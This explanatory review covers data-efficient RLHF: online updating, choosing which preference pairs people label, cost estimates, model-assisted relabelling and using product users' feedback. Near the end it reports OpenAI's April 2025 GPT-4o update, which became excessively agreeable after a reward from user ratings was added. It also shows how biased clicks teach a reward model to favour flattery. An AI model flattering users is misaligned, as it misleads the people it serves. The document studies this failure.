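Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got rapidly worse. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant, ε, to the signal for each response. If the reward model gives response y1 a probability p of beating y2, the signals are

```
signal for y1 = p − ½ + ε
signal for y2 = (1 − p) − ½ + ε
```

A positive signal makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. With p = 0.8 and no constant, the signals are +0.30 and −0.30. Adding a constant of ε = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, changes them to +0.35 and −0.25. The policy still learns which response is better, but it is now pushed towards text it has just written more strongly than away from it.

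The paper shows that this works but not why. A plausible explanation comes from Rafailov and colleagues' analysis of direct methods. Lowering the probability of a bad response raises the probability of other text, possibly text that nobody has compared. A small net push towards sampled responses should limit this shift. It might also make the policy repeat itself more, since both responses receive a positive signal even when they are equally good.

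Two simpler remedies, returning to a version saved before the collapse and training with a lower learning rate, gave worse results than the constant.

All four schedules also limit how fast the policy changes, using a KL penalty relative to a moving average of the policy's recent weights. In Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama's experiments, a similar moving reference accounted for most of the improvement over PPO. Since all four schedules have one here, it can't explain the differences between them.

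### Choosing which pair to label

Most online training leaves the choice of pairs to chance. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls the standard approach passive because it relies only on the policy's randomness to produce varied responses. Many of the resulting labels add almost no information, either because the two responses mean the same thing or because one is obviously better.

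Comparisons with an obvious winner are a problem in theory too. When one response scores five points higher than the other, the worse one wins only about once in 150 comparisons, so the label usually adds little information. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* points out that the guarantees for earlier online algorithms require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of the scores, and proposes an algorithm for which that number grows only polynomially. The improvement matters most for questions with objectively correct answers, where preferences are very one-sided.

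Asghari and colleagues look for pairs where the reward model is unsure which response people would choose. They attach 100 small heads to the reward model, all of which take the same internal representation of a response as input. Each head combines the main score with the outputs of two small networks. One network keeps its random initial weights, which makes the heads disagree at first. The other is trained on the labels, so the heads tend to agree more about the kinds of responses that people have already compared. The heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.

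Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. Every head predicts the probability that one response would beat the other, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predictions vary the most. Invented numbers show how this differs from simply looking for close calls:

| Pair | Predictions of the 100 heads | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the same answer | All 50% | 50% | 0 |
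| A good answer and a garbled one | All 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Two different answers | Half 20%, half 80% | 50% | 0.09 |

The variance distinguishes the first row from the third, which a rule that picked the average closest to 50 per cent couldn't do. The heads all predict that people would be split between the two wordings, so another label there would change their predictions little. A label on the two different answers would show which half of the heads is wrong.

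The team's examples follow this pattern. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

Choosing queries by uncertainty predates the online schedule. In *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found that this method achieved high performance with far fewer queries. Their reward model learned from the feedback while the language model stayed fixed, whereas the 2026 system updates both.

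*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates uncertainty with one head instead of a hundred. It starts from an ordinary trained reward model with a frozen backbone and a head of about 512 parameters, then uses the Laplace approximation to estimate how far those parameters could change before the model fits the labels noticeably worse. A score difference is uncertain if it depends on parameters that the labels only loosely determine, so the next comparison to label should be one with an uncertain score difference. However, the method describes uncertainty only around one fitted solution, while separate heads can reach different solutions.

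### How much each change saved

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the online schedule with chosen pairs matched offline training on 200,000. Every alternative to offline training did much better than it, and the online schedule with chosen pairs did best. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates as curves without listing the values, so we can't give the exact percentage of the gain that came from each schedule.

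The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, notes that periodic and plain online training helped but did not achieve the full saving in labels. Frequent updating alone therefore saved labels, but by less than a factor of ten, and the full saving also required choosing which pairs people compared.

The effect of choosing pairs is the easier one to isolate, because both online schedules train the policy in essentially the same way and differ mainly in which two responses get labeled. The version with chosen pairs also has a more complex main head, but the team found that this head didn't help the other schedules.

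The effect of updating more often is harder to isolate. Compared with the periodic schedule, the online one also continues from the latest policy instead of restarting, adds the constant that prevents collapse, and trains on the best and worst of 16 responses instead of a random pair. Any of these changes could raise the win rate even if the reward model were updated no more often. A cleaner test would keep everything else in the online schedule the same and update the reward model every 6,400 or 25,600 labels.

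### The thousandfold projection

The paper also projects that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline labels. To get there, the researchers took two of the schedules, offline training and online training with chosen pairs, and fitted a curve to each one's win rate w after n labels:

```
w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)
```

The constant a is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50 per cent, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Two schedules perform equally well when their curves have the same height. Writing a₁ and b₁ for the online schedule and a₂ and b₂ for the offline one gives

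```
n_offline = a₂ · (n_online / a₁)^(b₁/b₂)
```

The ratio b₁/b₂ determines how fast the advantage grows. Going from 20,000 online labels to a million is a 50-fold increase. If the offline equivalent goes from 200,000 to a billion, it increases 5,000-fold, so the ratio must be ln 5,000 / ln 50, or about 2.2.

Small changes to that ratio change the gain a lot. At a ratio of 1.8, a million online labels would be worth about 229 million offline labels, a gain of 229 instead of 1,000. At 1.5, the gain would be about 71. If the two curves had the same b, the gain would stay at 10.

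The projection also extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 available prompts, and it assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100 per cent, although a model of 9 billion parameters may reach the limit of its ability first. Unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured, the thousandfold gain is a guess about the shape of two curves, so it is too uncertain for a developer to rely on.

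### From a simulator to paid labellers

The measured gain also needs confirmation with people. The simulator produces labels instantly, without fatigue or shifting standards. Its choices exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes. Human choices may not follow it, and people may be least consistent on the pairs where a reward model is unsure.

The same simulator both provides the labels and judges the result, so any bias in it can raise the win rate. More efficient learning would exploit that bias sooner. A few hundred human comparisons at the end would test for this.

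The experiments cover one model of one size, and the team tuned each schedule by trial and error. The paper says it isn't meant to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. An independent team would have to work out many of the details itself, including settings that the stability of online training may depend on.

Whether frequent updates save money depends on the cost of each update. At $1.30 per label, 20,000 labels cost $26,000 and 200,000 cost $260,000, a difference of $234,000. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 requires 313 updates. At the earlier estimate of $2,000 in overhead per round, those updates would cost $626,000, which exceeds the saving on labels. The break-even cost is about $750 per update, or about $58 if labels cost only $0.10 each.

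An automated system can probably stay well below $750, since nobody needs to write new instructions or restart training after every 64 labels. Waiting for labels also costs money. At 2,500 labels a week, about the pace of the Skywork project's annotators, collecting 20,000 labels takes eight weeks, with about eight updates per working day. Reserving eight GPUs for that whole period at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $27,000, slightly more than the labels. The developer could release the GPUs between updates, but would then need to save and reload the models every hour or so.

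### Choosing pairs within a larger batch

A developer who receives labels every week can still choose which pairs to send for labeling. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, studied how to choose them when the responses already exist and only the labels are missing. They want the reward model to order every pair correctly with as few labels as possible.

For each pair, their method estimates the score difference and a margin of error. If the whole range lies above or below zero, the order is settled and more labels are unnecessary. Otherwise, the pair's remaining uncertainty is

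```
remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|
```

The algorithm labels the pair with the largest value. Three invented pairs show why both terms are needed:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair B. A rule that only reduces uncertainty would choose pair A, whose score difference is the most uncertain, even though its order is already known. A rule that selects for near-ties would choose pair C, even though its score difference is already known quite precisely.

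They prove that the difference can be large. In one constructed case, people's choices depend on q independent features, all with a weight of 1 except the last, which has a small weight s. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule based only on the margin of error needs about q/s² labels because it keeps collecting labels equally for all the features. Their rule needs about q + 1/s² because it stops collecting labels for the easy features early. With 20 features and s = 0.1, that is 2,000 labels against 120.

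Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a small reward head on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They chose 50 pairs at a time because waiting for each label before choosing the next pair is often impractical. Over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives. A rule that maximises the determinant of the information matrix, the quantity that lazy updating monitors, did well early and then improved more slowly. A rule that looks for near-ties did worse early and then improved faster.

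They also had the reward heads choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated their method's choices above those of all five alternatives at three labelling budgets. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, though, and the advantage over the determinant rule was small. The policy never changed in these experiments, so they didn't test the effect of a reward model going out of date.

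A reward model also may not need to get every pair right. In the constructed case, most of the 120 labels go to a feature that hardly affects anyone's choice, so policy training would lose very little if the reward model got that feature wrong. Asghari and colleagues' rule would stop selecting pairs that differ only in that feature once its heads all predicted roughly even odds. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning from fixed datasets in general, argues that reducing uncertainty helps most where good policies are likely to go. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the policy trained on it.

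### Why delay makes the choice worse

An adaptive rule for choosing comparisons can use only the labels already collected. With a total of 10,000 labels, the rule can revise its choices 199 times after the first batch if each batch has 50 labels, but only four times if each has 2,000.

Within a batch, the rule may also ask nearly the same question many times. Suppose that 50 pairs all test whether people like bullet points, and that the uncertainty about this preference has a variance of 1. If people are close to evenly split, each label adds 0.25 units of information, and the variance after m labels is

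```
variance = 1 / (1 + 0.25·m)
```

The first label reduces the variance from 1 to 0.80. The fiftieth reduces it from 0.0755 to 0.0741, a reduction about 140 times smaller. A rule that used each label to choose the next pair would have switched to a different pair long before the fiftieth label.

The developer can avoid much of this repetition without waiting for labels. The estimated difference can't be updated until the labels arrive, but the margin of error depends mainly on which pairs people compare rather than on their answers, so the developer can reduce it as soon as a pair enters the batch. After a few pairs about bullet points, the margin of error on that question is smaller, and the rule selects pairs about something else. The determinant rule hardly depends on people's answers, so delayed labels do little harm, but this also means it can't favor the pairs that turn out to be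 difficult.

Delay causes a further problem when the policy is training at the same time. At 64 labels per update, a queue of 1,000 waiting requests, like the one in Ziegler and colleagues' project, holds about 16 batches. People would be labeling responses from a policy about 16 updates old. The selection rule would also have chosen each pair without the labels from the batches ahead of it, so those labels would already have settled some of the comparisons by the time a person saw them.

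None of these experiments varied the delay itself, so the size of the loss is unknown. The best indirect evidence comes from a comparison of one large batch of human labels with several smaller ones.

### Sending only doubtful pairs to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label a whole dataset and then used human labels to correct it. Their method decides which labels to check as follows:

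1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the results.
2. The reward model scores the pairs. A large positive gap between the response that GPT-4o chose and the one it rejected means that the two models agree.
3. If the reward model strongly prefers the rejected response, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the doubtful pairs, starting near the cutoff for automatic reversal.
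4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on the machine labels that look reliable. The process then repeats.

Step 2 relies on a reward model learning the common patterns in its training data more easily than the exceptions. If GPT-4o is right about most pairs, its mistakes will tend to conflict with those patterns. The method can't find a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the reward model would learn it as one of the patterns, so the researchers also have people check a small sample of the apparently easy pairs at the beginning.

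The researchers used two public datasets, Anthropic's assistant conversations and Reddit summaries. They ran the corrections on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label all of it. On the conversations, human labels for 6 per cent of the full dataset raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. On the summaries, labels for 7 per cent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. The targeted labels improved accuracy almost 16 times as much as the same number of randomly chosen labels on the conversations, and about five times as much on the summaries.

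The researchers then trained policies with DPO on the relabelled data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the supervised model, which gave these win rates:

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

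Xu and colleagues suggest the targeted labels beat a fully human dataset because their method filters out inconsistent judgements. The accuracy figures need some caution because Bai and colleagues, who collected the conversation data, never got their own reward models above about 74 per cent on the policies' responses. An accuracy of 89.6 per cent suggests that the test labels here were unusually easy to predict. Real labellers would probably disagree more, especially on the doubtful pairs.

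When the researchers neither gave human labels extra weight nor left out unreliable machine labels, accuracy on the conversations rose only from 75.0 to 75.8 per cent over five iterations, about the same as without any human labels. Accuracy reached 87.7 per cent when they repeated each human label four times and left out the unreliable machine labels. Human labels still helped when the researchers left out the unreliable machine labels but did not repeat the human ones. The gains were smaller than with repetition in the early iterations, but larger in the later ones.

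For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 6 per cent is 6,000 human labels, which cost $7,800 at $1.30 each. Machine labels at $0.02 each add $2,000, for a total of $9,800 instead of $130,000. The saving is proportionally larger than Asghari and colleagues' tenfold gain, but it applies to a fixed set of responses. A developer whose policy has changed would have to generate new pairs and start again.

Collecting the human labels over several iterations improved accuracy by up to 4.2 per cent compared with collecting them all at once. Smaller batches, such as 4 per cent of the pairs instead of 8 per cent, brought no clear benefit. Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches, because each additional one takes more computing time and means another wait for labellers. This schedule suits a vendor that delivers every week. A team can get much of the value of adaptive selection from a single correction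 halfway through, at least while the responses stay the same.

### Feedback from a product's users

A product with many users can collect feedback continuously without a labelling contract. The company behind the code editor Cursor described doing this in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests edits, which users accept or ignore, and the company trains the model directly on those decisions, without a separate reward model. It released new versions several times a day, and took about two hours to release one and collect the data for the next training step. An accepted edit is an unusually good signal because the user has a reason to judge it correctly.

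Collecting preferences is harder for chatbots, since most users never rate an answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) instead uses ordinary conversations, including users' natural-language feedback and conversation history. Its models adapted to individual users better than strong baselines did. But the experiments used a fixed collection of conversations, and the paper leaves a continually updated product for future work. Meta's character chatbot went through 15 versions with live tests on users, but its preference labels came from annotators.

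When feedback is free, an extra round costs only its $2,000 in overhead, which raises the best number of rounds in the earlier cost model from 3.9 to 9. If automation also cuts the overhead to $100, the best number rises to 180. The scaling law behind the model stops making sense well before that many rounds, so the formula no longer gives a useful limit. The limit then depends on how quickly feedback accumulates and how long it takes to test a new version.

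Free feedback is also noisier. For small effects, the information in a binary label is proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is the probability that the label matches a careful judgement. A paid label that is right 75 per cent of the time gives 0.25, and a click that is right 55 per cent of the time gives 0.01, so it takes 25 clicks to replace one paid label, or 250,000 to replace a $13,000 batch of 10,000 paid labels. If one answer in a hundred gets a rating, the product has to produce 25 million answers to collect that many clicks. A large chatbot can do this quickly, but a small company's internal tool may never produce that many answers.

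Collecting more clicks doesn't correct a bias in them. Suppose careful judges prefer a frank answer to a flattering one 75 per cent of the time, while users prefer it only 45 per cent of the time. If a developer combines 10,000 paid labels from the judges with 250,000 clicks from users, the frank answer wins only 46 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score flattering answers higher.

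OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Frequent retraining on the same ratings would have reinforced the problem.

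User feedback is safer as a guide to where paid labels should go. A developer can send labellers the answers with bad ratings, along with a random sample of the rest to catch problems that users like or don't notice. People can also compare the new version with the old one before each release. A check with 200 comparisons at $1.30 each costs $260, or $39,000 a month at five releases a day. The cost of these checks may therefore limit how often a developer can retrain, even if the training feedback is free.
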